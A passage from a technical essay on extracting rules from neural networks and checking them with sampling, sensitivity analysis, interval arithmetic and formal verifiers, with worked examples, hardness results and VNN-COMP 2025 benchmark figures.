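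Networks trained to resist these attacks still often fail. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 of them, published between 2018 and 2024 and tested with a standard set of four attacks. The table gives averages for two of the four groups and results for the most robust CIFAR-10 network.

| Networks | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
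|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 | 8 of 255 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 8 of 255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 | 4 of 255 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 network, the attacks turned a correct answer into a wrong one for about 18% of the test images. The true figure may be higher. *LiST* (2026) points out that an attack can miss the worst alteration, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the accuracy a network can guarantee.

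Newer and larger models have the same weakness. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), recent commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, misidentified altered pictures, for example calling a panda a dog. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that minimal changes to a text could sharply reduce the accuracy of models that reason in internal numbers instead of written words.

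This evidence comes mostly from images and text, whereas most rule extraction concerns tables with perhaps ten or twenty columns. A small network trained on such a table has far fewer inputs whose effects can add up, and it may well be smooth, but an analyst who relies on this needs to know how smooth it is.

### If the slope has a known limit

A network's Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

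|N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ L · (distance from x to x′)

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the steepest slope anywhere, in any direction. If an analyst knows L, tests really can prove a rule, and sometimes very few are needed.

For the example network, let the score be 1.2 − x1 − x2, so that an input is safe when its score is at least 0. The score changes fastest along the diagonal, where its slope is √2. At (0.3, 0.3), the centre of the box from 0 to 0.6, the score is 0.6. The corners are the furthest points from the centre, at a distance of 0.3·√2, so the score can change by at most √2 × 0.3·√2 = 0.6 within the box. It therefore never falls below 0 there, so a single probe is enough to prove the rule. The same argument correctly fails for the 0.7 box, where the score at the centre is 0.5 but could fall by as much as 0.7.

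This was an unusually convenient case, because the score falls steadily towards one corner. A more complicated network needs probes throughout the region. Divide a cube with d inputs, each from 0 to 1, into small cubes of side s, and probe the centre of each one. Every input is then within s√d/2 of a probe, so the score changes by at most L·s√d/2 between them. Suppose the score at every probe is on the correct side of the threshold by at least a margin m. The rule then holds everywhere if L·s√d/2 is at most m, which means that s can be at most 2m/(L√d). The number of probes is (1/s)^d, or

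(L√d/2m)^d.

For L = 10 and m = 0.1, the formula gives these numbers:

| Inputs | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 17 billion |
| 10 | about 10^22 |
| 20 | about 10^47 |

A program can save a lot of work by using larger cubes where the margin is larger, but with 20 inputs it would have to avoid nearly all of the 10^47 probes. Smoothness therefore lets tests cover the points between them in principle, but in practice this works only when there are only a few inputs, because the number of probes soon becomes too large to run.

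The analyst also has to find L. The steepest slope among the tested points is only a lower limit on it. On the grid of 10,201 points, the steepest slope found for the network with the spike is at most √2, although the sides of the spike have a slope of at least 250. An upper limit has to be computed from the weights. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it efficiently for every such network. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, found that for two other ways of measuring distance, it is hard even to approximate L to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

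Finding a network's steepest slope is easier when there are few inputs, but the computing time still rises steeply with each added input. A direct method lists all the network's linear pieces and picks the steepest. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units has up to about n^d pieces, so 100 units can give about 10^10 pieces for 5 inputs and 10^40 for 20. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible in the worst case, if a widely used assumption about the difficulty of certain logic problems is correct.

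However, a proof can use any upper bound on L instead of its exact value. The easiest bound to compute is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, but Brau and colleagues describe it as typically far too pessimistic. Wurm's function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) illustrates this. Its steepest slope is 1, but its first layer has the weights 1 and 1 and its second has 1 and −1, so each layer has a constant of √2 and their product is 2. Feeding the output through nine more copies of the function doesn't change it, since it is already between 0 and 1, so the true constant remains 1 while the product rises to 2^10, or 1,024. For a network with five inputs, overestimating L by that factor would multiply the number of probes by about 10^15.

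Better upper limits exist. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an optimisation method whose limits almost equalled the true constant for networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. NP-hardness concerns the most difficult cases, and these results suggest that a particular network may be much easier. But better limits do not make the grid small enough to test. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even with L = 1 and m = 1 the formula gives 14^784, a number with 899 digits.

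Another approach is to build networks whose L is known from the start. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to 2 billion parameters in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. For a yes-or-no classifier, a single run then guarantees that no change to the input shorter than m/L can alter the answer, where m is the margin at that input. Brau and colleagues give a similar formula for several classes.

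Their largest CIFAR-10 network classified 92.7% of test images correctly. For 81.7% of the images, its answer was correct and provably stayed the same under any change with a total length of up to 36/255 (about 0.14). On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the figures were 57.0% and 41.2%. These proofs weaken any claim that smoothness is useless for large networks.

But these guarantees cover very small regions. A change of length 0.14, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by less than one step out of 255. By comparison, a box that lets all 3,072 values range from 0 to 0.7 extends about 19 from its centre to its corners. The guarantees also apply only to networks built in this way, whereas rule extraction usually starts with a network someone else has already trained. Brau and colleagues report that standard attention layers have no finite constant over unlimited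 inputs, so a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, may not have one either.

### Combining ranges from single inputs

Premise 3 concerns the way sensitivity methods build boxes. In the two-input example, the violations take up a small corner of the 0.7 box and the output there reaches only 0.2. With more inputs, the corner becomes harder to find and the output there becomes larger. Consider a version of the network with ten inputs, each from 0 to 1:

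N(x1, …, x10) = ReLU(x1 + … + x10 − 5.2).

When all ten inputs are 0.5, their sum is 5.0. Each input can rise to 0.7 on its own before the network becomes unsafe, so growing a box from this point gives the rule "if all ten inputs are from 0 to 0.7, then safe". At the corner of the box where every input is 0.7, the sum is 7.0 and the output is 1.8.

The next table extends the example to other numbers of inputs. The threshold is always 0.2 above the sum at the starting point, so the search always produces the 0.7 box. The shares assume that inputs are spread evenly over the box.

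| Inputs | Threshold | Share of the box that violates the rule | Output at the far corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.1% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 0.32% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 0.014% | 3.8 |

The share shrinks because a violation requires most of the inputs to be high at the same time, which becomes less likely as the number of inputs grows. The worst output grows because each additional input contributes another 0.2 at the corner. The rule for 20 inputs has a violation rate about 300 times lower than the rule for two, yet its worst mistake is 19 times larger.

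Making the rule true greatly reduces its coverage. The largest box with equal sides that contains no violations runs from 0 to 0.52 in each of the ten inputs and fills only about 5% of the 0.7 box. Anyone who judges rules by coverage would see this as a huge loss to remove the 0.32% of inputs that violate the rule.

Changing inputs in pairs reveals some interactions but can miss larger ones. It works in the ten-input example, where raising any two inputs from 0.5 to 0.7 brings the sum to 5.4. But if the threshold were 6.9, raising nine inputs to 0.7 would give a sum of only 6.8, and the violation in the same box would appear only when all ten were high. To be sure of finding interactions of any size, the analyst would have to test every combination of low and high values. This takes only 1,024 probes for ten inputs, but the number doubles with each added input, as it did with each unmentioned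 symptom in Saito and Nakano's rules.

Testing all the corners proves the rule only if the highest output must be at a corner. This is true of both ten-input networks, because each applies a ReLU to a single weighted sum. Since no weight is negative, a single probe with every input at 0.7 decides whether the rule is true, just as one test was enough for a diagnosis that no unmentioned symptom could count against. Sensitivity analysis can therefore settle the rule here, but the analyst has to establish from the weights that each input pushes the output in only one direction. Derivatives at sample points cannot establish this, because the sign might be different elsewhere. In a general network, the highest output may also be inside the box, as with the spike at (0.305, 0.305), and testing every corner could miss it.

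### Good averages and bad worst cases

Averages also hide the problem in the ten-input network. Over the 0.7 box, the average output is about 0.0005, while the output at the corner is more than 3,000 times that. An analyst who drew 300 random probes from the box would have a 38% chance of finding no violations of the rule. In that case, the sampling bound would correctly limit the violation rate to about 1%, but it would not limit how unsafe a violation could be.

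The low failure rate also depends on the inputs varying independently. Suppose the ten inputs are temperatures in different parts of a plant, and a fault in the cooling system makes them all rise together. If all ten are equal at any moment, and their shared value is spread evenly between 0 and 0.7, the rule fails whenever that value is above 0.52. This happens about 26% of the time instead of 0.32%. An analyst who checked the rule with independent random inputs would greatly underestimate how often it fails during such a fault.

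Defenders of sensitivity analysis can reply that global indices were designed for this problem. Total Sobol indices include interactions between inputs. In the two-input network they are about twice the first-order indices, a clear sign that single-input ranges should not be combined.

However, the indices measure how much interactions matter on average, without locating them. The spike at (0.305, 0.305) makes a true rule false but affects only about one input in 31,000, and adding it to the network changes the total indices by about 0.0001. A random sample of 65,536 points, the largest that Miao and Matveev used for their diabetes network, would include about two points on the spike. Someone who looked at the outputs at those two points might notice the problem, but nobody could detect it from the indices.

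Only a total index of exactly 0 would rule out a rare but large effect. An estimate from a finite sample cannot distinguish 0 from a very small number, so the argument returns to premise 1.

### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Feature attribution methods score how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction. Two of the most common, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image. One might expect them to be more reliable than a single derivative because they use information from well beyond the input itself.

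*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can tell from an attribution how a model's output would change if one input moved within a given distance of its current value. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

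When a model has only one input, completeness makes that input's attribution equal to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. The models x, 1 − x and the constant 0.5 all output 0.5 at x = 0.5. If the baseline is spread evenly from 0 to 1, each model's average output is also 0.5, so all three attributions are 0. Yet the first model rises with the input, the second falls and the third does not depend on it. A program that left inputs with zero attribution out of its rules would discard the only input that the first two models use.

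Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any local behaviour and any attribution. They construct a model that has both by choosing its outputs far from the input so that the baseline average gives the required attribution. For any test based only on the attribution, the worst-case detection rate is therefore no higher than the worst-case false alarm rate, so in the worst case the test is no better than tossing a coin.

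The proof makes two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the distance in question, as an all-black image usually does, and the class of possible models must include simple piecewise linear functions with the required behaviour. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that limiting the Lipschitz constant would not by itself make these methods reliable.

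The theorem is about the worst model in the class, so a critic could say that it has little to do with the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies. The first is a calculation for simple models of the form ax^n − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under conditions they specify, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

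The second is an experiment on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, with ten networks trained on each. Single inputs were varied by up to 10% of their range to measure how the output actually changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. These results support the critic in one respect, because small tabular networks may be simple enough for derivatives to work fairly well, but an analyst cannot use them to identify those networks in advance.

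Other researchers disagree about how much complexity causes attribution to fail. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when depth is limited. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution can fail even for extremely simple functions when some inputs are correlated. It proposes giving attributions to groups of inputs instead of single ones, which fits the ten-input example, where no single input accounts for the violations.

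Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct remedy, choosing an exact question and running the model many times to answer it. If the model's Lipschitz constant has a known limit, they can guarantee how often this works. Suppose the limit is 1 and the analyst wants to know whether changing some inputs by up to 5% could change the output by more than 1%. For one input, five random probes detect such a change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Ten inputs take about 20,000 probes, and if the number keeps growing at that rate, 20 inputs would take about 200 million. Even that many probes could miss a real change up to one time in ten.

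## Rules proved for every input, and their cost

To prove a rule, a program has to reason at once about all the inputs that meet the rule's condition. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single values and calculates a range that must contain the output.

Calculating limits on a network's output takes only a few operations. The smallest possible sum of two quantities is the sum of their lower limits, and the largest is the sum of their upper limits. Multiplying by a positive weight scales both limits, and a negative weight also swaps them. The output of a ReLU or sigmoid unit never falls as its weighted sum rises, so applying the activation function to the sum's limits gives the output's limits. Repeating these steps layer by layer gives an interval for the network's output.

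In the example network, if both inputs are between 0 and 0.6, then x1 + x2 − 1.2 is between −1.2 and 0, so its ReLU is exactly 0. This short calculation proves the rule for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box. For the 0.7 box, the weighted sum is between −1.2 and 0.2, so the output is between 0 and 0.2. This doesn't prove the rule, which is false for that box. Requiring a proof reduces coverage. The 0.6 box contains 53% of the safe region, while the safe part of the 0.7 box contains 69%.

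Interval arithmetic can also fail to prove a true rule. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is 0 for every x. If x is from 0 to 1, each unit's output is also from 0 to 1, and subtracting one interval from the other gives −1 to 1. The upper limit combines the first unit's highest output with the second unit's lowest, which can't occur together because both units receive the same x. So interval arithmetic can't prove the rule "if x is from 0 to 1, then the output is at most 0.6", even though it is true. When a proof fails, the rule may be false, or the calculated interval may just be too wide.

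Splitting the range of x into 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 proves the rule, because the calculated output for each half is between −0.5 and 0.5. But proving that the output is at most 0.01 takes 100 slices, and cutting each of ten inputs into 100 slices gives 10^20 boxes.

### Validity interval analysis

Thrun made interval methods more powerful by passing information backwards through the network as well as forwards. The technique, validity interval analysis, gives every unit an interval, including the hidden and output units. It proves a rule by assuming that a violation exists and looking for a contradiction:

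1. Set the input intervals to the rule's condition, and give the output unit an interval that contradicts the rule's conclusion. Give each hidden unit its widest possible interval.
2. Work forwards. For each unit, find the smallest and largest weighted sums that the previous layer's intervals allow, and narrow the unit's interval to match.
3. Work backwards. For each unit, find the smallest and largest outputs that are compatible with the next layer's intervals, and narrow its interval again.
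4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 across all the layers until the intervals stop shrinking or a contradiction appears.

A contradiction means that no input can meet the condition and also produce the forbidden output, so the rule is true. Steps 2 and 3 use linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when other weighted sums must stay within limits. Thrun makes this possible by converting the interval for each unit's output into an interval for its weighted sum, which removes the curved activation function from the problem.

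The backward step solves the problem with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). If the output were above 0.6, the first unit's output would have to be above 0.6 and the second's below 0.4. Then x would have to be both above 0.6 and below 0.4, which is impossible, so this proves the rule without any splitting.

For the 0.7 box, the method starts from the assumption that the output is above 0, so x1 + x2 must be above 1.2. Neither input can exceed 0.7, so each must be above 0.5. The intervals then stop shrinking, and the rule stays unproved. But any violation must have both inputs above 0.5, so the rest of the box is safe. Two box rules describe the rest, one with x1 at most 0.5 and x2 at most 0.7, and the other with these limits swapped. Both are true, and together they cover 66% of the safe region, almost as much as the safe part of the original box. Saito and Nakano's repair of the same box needed a known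 unsafe example and still left some violations.

Validity interval analysis can still miss true rules, because each linear program considers only one layer of weights. Consider ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), which is 0 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1. To prove that the output is always below 0.5 for these inputs, the method supposes that it is at least 0.5 and looks for a contradiction. The backward step then requires the first unit's output, and therefore x1 + x2, to be at least 0.5. But each input can still take any value from 0 to 1, so the intervals stop shrinking and no contradiction appears. Thrun acknowledged this weakness. Analysing several layers together would prove more rules, but Thrun warned that fast methods for doing so might produce rules that describe the network inaccurately.

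The analysis only checks rules, so Thrun described two ways to search for candidates. One starts with a single input and enlarges a box around it in small steps, as long as each larger box passes the check. The other starts with very general rules, such as "everything is safe", and splits each box for which it cannot prove the rule. The robot-arm experiment used the first method, starting a new box whenever a random arm position fell outside all the existing ones. The table shows how much of the space of possible arm positions the "safe" and "unsafe" rules covered together.

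| Rules | Average coverage of one rule | Coverage of all the rules together |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

The later rules are small because they fill the gaps near the boundary. The first ten rules would have covered about 98% of the space if none had overlapped, so a search that avoided overlaps might have needed far fewer rules. Even so, 10,000 rules is a lot for a network with five hidden units.

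### Correctness, coverage and the number of rules

Filer and Austin also insisted on proved boxes and ended up with long lists of rules. They used forward interval arithmetic to check boxes and a recursive search to find them. According to Corbett-Clark, they needed 947 rules to reach 88% accuracy on a data set with two inputs and fewer than a hundred examples, while the network itself was 96% accurate. On a second data set, with four inputs, about 2,000 rules came close to the network's accuracy, and cutting the list to about 60 rules reduced accuracy by roughly 20%.

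Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic* (2003), found boxes by gradient descent. Their program starts with a single point and adjusts the limits of its box until the output for the stated class is between 0.5 and 1 and every other output is between 0 and 0.5. They ran it from a grid of starting points, skipping those that earlier rules covered. The computation needed to scan the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so they chose data sets with at most six inputs.

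For one of the Monk's problems, an average of about 8,900 rules covered 81.1% of the test points. A finer grid raised the number of rules to about 47,200 but the coverage to only 81.3%. That problem has just 432 possible inputs, so a table of the network's answers would be less than a hundredth as long as the longer list of rules. For one network trained on liver disorders, a single rule covered 89% of the test points. A proved rule can cover that much only if the network gives nearly the whole input space the same class.

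Corbett-Clark explained why boxes do so badly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a class contains every input whose d components are at least 0 and add up to at most 1. This region has volume 1/d!. The largest box that fits inside it has sides of length 1/d and volume 1/d^d, so it fills d!/d^d of the region.

| Inputs | Share of the region that the largest box fills |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 9.4% |
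| 10 | 0.036% |
| 20 | 0.0000023% |

The problem also arises with curved boundaries. If a class occupies a ball in input space, the largest box that fits inside it covers 64% of the ball with two inputs but only 0.4% with ten.

Corbett-Clark's solution was to use "city-block" rules. A city-block rule starts from a typical case, adds up the weighted distances of all the inputs from that case, and applies if the total is at most 1. Its edges can slant, so one rule can cover the whole region in the table. Corbett-Clark compared boxes and city-block rules on a network that predicted heart disease in 270 patients from 13 items of information about each. With 1,000 rules per class, boxes covered 27% of the patients and city-block rules covered 99%. Just two city-block rules covered 91%, and they agreed with the network on every patient they covered.

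Corbett-Clark then allowed the rules to cross the boundary slightly, lowering the required comparative safety from 1 to 0.43. Two rules now covered 261 patients (97%) but disagreed with the network on 3 of them. Corbett-Clark concluded that a set of rules can usually have two of three desirable properties: safety, wide coverage and a short list. The heart disease rules seem to have come close to all three, but each is hard to read because it adds up 13 contributions. The network was also unusually easy to describe because its single hidden unit gave it a flat boundary, which suits a rule with slanted edges.

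Exact extraction instead uses as many regions as it takes to describe the network exactly. Around 2000, Ofer Melnik and Jordan Pollack developed an algorithm that finds the exact decision regions of networks of threshold units, which are either on or off. The algorithm represents the regions as polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. The same idea works for a ReLU network, because each pattern of on and off units applies to a polytope of inputs. The example network has two such patterns, which give the two oblique rules from the first section, but a larger network can have far too many to list.

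### How hard it is to check a rule

Wurm proved that checking a rule for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. The proof turns 3SAT, a logic problem, into a question about a rule. A 3SAT problem has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables and is true if at least one of them has the value the clause specifies, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true.

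Wurm builds a network from such a problem as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input from 0 to 1.
2. Two values represent each variable. One stands for "true" and rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0.5 up to 1. The other stands for "false" and rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0.5 down to 0.
3. For each clause, the network adds up the three relevant values and caps the total at 1.
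4. The output adds up the clause totals, subtracts one less than the number of clauses, and replaces any negative result with 0.

If some assignment makes every clause true, setting the inputs to match gives an output of 1. If there is no such assignment, the output is 0 everywhere, because rounding each component of any input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that makes at least one clause false. All three of that clause's values must then be 0 at the original input too, so the clause totals add up to no more than the amount subtracted in step 4.

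The rule "if every input is from 0 to 1, then the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when the 3SAT problem has no solution. A fast method for checking every rule would also solve every 3SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Relaxing the rule does not make it easier to check, because the highest output is either 0 or 1, so deciding whether it stays below 0.5 is just as hard.

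Random testing also works poorly on these networks. If a problem has 30 variables and a single solution, every violation rounds to that solution, so violations take up at most about a billionth of the input space.

The "co-" in co-NP refers to the difference between proving a rule and refuting one. Someone who knows an input that breaks a rule can prove the rule false by listing which units are on and off at that input. Linear programming can then quickly confirm that an input with that pattern breaks the rule. Nobody knows of equally short evidence that would work for every true rule.

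Wurm's result also applies to oblique rules, M-of-N rules and monotonicity rules, such as "raising x1 never lowers the output". To check a monotonicity rule, Wurm places two copies of the network side by side, gives one copy the higher value of x1, and compares their outputs. Such checks could prove that each input always moves the output in the same direction. When that condition holds, testing one corner of the box is enough to decide whether a box rule is true.

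Like the hardness results for Lipschitz constants, the theorem concerns the worst case, so rules for a particular trained network may still be easy to check. Thrun verified extracted rules thirty years before Wurm, who reported knowing of no earlier attempt. Verification has become a research field of its own since Thrun's work.

That field has turned Wurm's kind of construction into a test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 100 networks built from random 3SAT problems with 2 to 100 variables. Three of the seven competing verifiers, which are programs that try to prove a rule or find a violation, gave the right answer for all 100. This is consistent with the theorem, since modern logic solvers can easily solve most random problems of this size, but it shows that co-NP-completeness alone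 is a poor reason to give up on checking a rule.

### What current verifiers can prove

The best verifiers in the 2025 competition combined two ideas. The first is to bound each unit's output with two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. If x is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) is at least x/2 and at most (x + 1)/2. Subtracting the lower line from the upper one shows that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is at most 0.5, whereas plain interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1. Both units' bounds are written in terms of x, so part of the uncertainty cancels.

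The second idea is branch and bound. When the limits are too loose to settle the rule, the verifier splits the problem into cases and calculates new limits for each. It can split by whether a unit is on or off. In this example, both units output x when x is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the difference is exactly 0 in both cases. A larger network can have a huge number of cases, but good limits let the verifier settle many of them at once. Graphics processors speed this up further by working on many cases in parallel.

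The table shows how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the competition's benchmarks. A rule counts as solved if the verifier proved it or found a violation within the time limit.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Inputs | Rules solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety of control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
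| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

ACAS Xu is the closest of these to traditional rule extraction. Its 45 networks recommend turns to keep aircraft from colliding. Each has 300 hidden units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. The rules are essentially box rules, with ranges for the inputs and a condition on the outputs. With a limit of about two minutes per rule, three verifiers solved all 186 rules, proving 139 and finding violations of the other 47. When researchers first checked these rules, some checks took days and others never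 finished.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its rules are to solve. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the rules for VGG-16 and only 62.5% of those for the transformers. One reason is that transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU. Another is that the organisers of the transformer benchmark had removed the rules that a simple method could prove or an attack could refute.

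The size of the region a rule covers also matters. The VGG-16 rules cover changes to the pixels of one image, and the transformer rules hold only when each colour value changes by at most 1 step out of 255. A rule that describes a whole network has to cover much more. The control benchmark comes closest, since its rules apply to every state within the system's limits, but its networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

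SobolBox, one of the competition's seven entrants, tests rules by sampling instead of proving them. Without using the network's internals, it tries well-spread sample points, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and reports a rule as true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these positive answers as high-confidence but unsound. They were quite reliable for networks with few inputs. SobolBox solved all 60 rules in a benchmark with four inputs and gave one wrong answer on ACAS Xu. On the 3SAT networks, however, it gave 33 wrong answers out of 100. Across the main benchmarks, the organisers counted 55 wrong answers, or 437 when they allowed for rounding errors of up to a millionth in checking violations.

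Verifiers that reason about every input can also be wrong, because they are complicated programs that may contain bugs. One benchmark consisted of 50 false rules whose violations were deliberately hard to find. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the rules as proved, and another verifier, CORA, reported 18. α,β-CROWN found violations of all 50, though its team had proposed the benchmark.

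Rounding is a separate problem because a proof usually treats the network as an exact mathematical function, while a computer rounds each calculation. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a rule on one machine but not on another. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, allow for rounding in their limits. Anyone who relies on a proved rule currently has to trust the verifier too, so a longer-term goal of the competition is to make verifiers produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

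These tools are becoming easier for engineers to use. MathWorks' commercial software has supported the winning verifier since the first release of 2026, and the company's *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run it there. VNN-COMP scheduled its next competition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

### Using sensitivity to propose rules for a verifier

A verifier needs a rule to check, and sensitivity analysis can supply one. In the 1990s, Thrun similarly suggested learning a decision tree from the network's training data and checking its rules with validity interval analysis. The source of the candidates can be unreliable, because a bad candidate wastes computing time but never becomes a proved rule.

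Sensitivities can also guide the repair of a rule that fails. Suppose an input is unsafe when 4·x1 + x2 exceeds 3, and varying one input at a time from (0.5, 0.5) gives a box with x1 at most 0.625 and x2 at most 1. The weighted sum can reach 3.5 in that box, which is 0.5 too high. Lowering the limit on x1 by 0.125 fixes this and keeps 80% of the box, whereas the limit on x2 would have to fall by 0.5, which keeps only 50%. Lowering the limit on the input with the steeper slope is therefore the better choice here, and a verifier would confirm that the repaired rule holds.

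Another approach is to build the guarantee into the sensitivity measure itself. Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, cut one input's range into slices and leave all the other inputs free to vary over their full ranges. For each slice, interval arithmetic gives an interval that contains the output. The sensitivity index is

S = 1 − (average width of the output intervals for the slices) / (width of the output interval for the whole range),

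when the slices are equally wide. If slicing an input narrows the output intervals a lot, the input has a high index.

For the example network, the output interval for the whole square is from 0 to 0.8. Cutting x1 into ten slices gives output intervals with an average width of 0.36, so the index is 1 − 0.36/0.8, or 0.55. The output interval for the first two slices is exactly 0, which proves the rule "if x1 is from 0 to 0.2, then safe", whatever the value of x2. A Sobol index can't prove such a rule. One-at-a-time variation can't either, because it holds x2 fixed.

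Ochnio and de Angelis tested the method on a network with five ReLU units that approximates a cubic curve. They varied its 16 weights and biases instead of its input, using 50 slices for each. The method's ranking of these parameters broadly agreed with the Sobol indices and took about 300 seconds to compute, compared with 600 for the indices. When they replaced interval arithmetic with sampling, parameters that had no effect appeared to matter. They advise against the sampled version for models with more than five inputs.

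Their test was favourable to interval arithmetic, since each weight appears only once in that network's formula. The network's input appears five times, once in each hidden unit, so varying it would bring back the problem with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). An input with an index of 0 can also still affect the output, although they interpret 0 as meaning that the output does not depend on the input at all. For example, suppose a function equals x2 when x1 is below 0.5 and 1 − x2 otherwise. Its output ranges from 0 to 1 in every slice of x1, so x1 has an index of 0 even though it reverses the effect of x2.

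Verified perturbation analysis, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures sensitivity by the worst case around a single input. A verifier first computes an upper limit on how far the prediction could shift towards another class if every component of the input varied within a small range. It then repeats the calculation with some components frozen, and the reduction in the limit is their importance score. At (0.5, 0.5) in the example network, if both components can change by up to 0.2, the output can reach 0.2. If either component is frozen, the output stays at 0, so each scores 0.2, although both derivatives there are 0. In larger networks, the score is the difference between two proved upper limits, either of which may be loose, so the ranking of the components is not proved.

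A formal explanation turns a single prediction into a rule. It is a set of input values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other inputs take, and from which no value can be left out. To find one, a program frees one input at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the prediction could change. If it could, the program fixes that input again. At (0.1, 0.5), the program can free x2, because x1 + x2 cannot exceed 1.1, but it cannot also free x1. The explanation is "x1 is 0.1", and widening that value as far as the verifier can prove the prediction holds gives the rule "if x1 is from 0 to 0.2, then safe". At (0.5, 0.5), the program can free neither input, so the explanation includes both.

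The order in which the program frees the inputs can change the explanation. At (0.1, 0.1), either input alone guarantees the prediction, so the program keeps whichever it tries to free second. Trying the least sensitive inputs first is a sensible way to look for a short explanation, and a poor order can make the explanation longer but not false. The main drawback is the number of proofs, since each input needs its own call to the verifier. Explaining one prediction about a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 calls if the program treats every colour value separately.

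## Image classifiers and language models

The sensitivity methods of the 1990s worked on meaningful inputs, such as a symptom, a temperature or the length of a petal. Rules that give each input an interval do not suit a colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which has three million inputs, or a language model's prompt, which is text. Researchers have therefore changed what they vary, and much of the work on images produces maps of important pixels instead of rules.

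### Why a pixel or a token is a poor variable

A condition in a rule is useful only if it means the same thing for every input. For a robot arm, "the second joint is at most 90.5 degrees" meets this requirement. But the pixel in row 300 and column 400 may show a cat's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next, and moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel value without changing the animal. A true box rule around one photograph would therefore cover little except near-copies of it.

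Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a number, but the numbering is arbitrary, so an interval such as "token 500 to token 700" groups unrelated words. Inserting one word at the start of a prompt also shifts the position of every later token. Testing every possible prompt is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^141 prompts of 30 tokens.

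Changing one small part at a time also misses interactions between parts. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) give the example of a face. Covering only an eye or only the mouth may barely lower a classifier's score, while covering both may lower it a lot.

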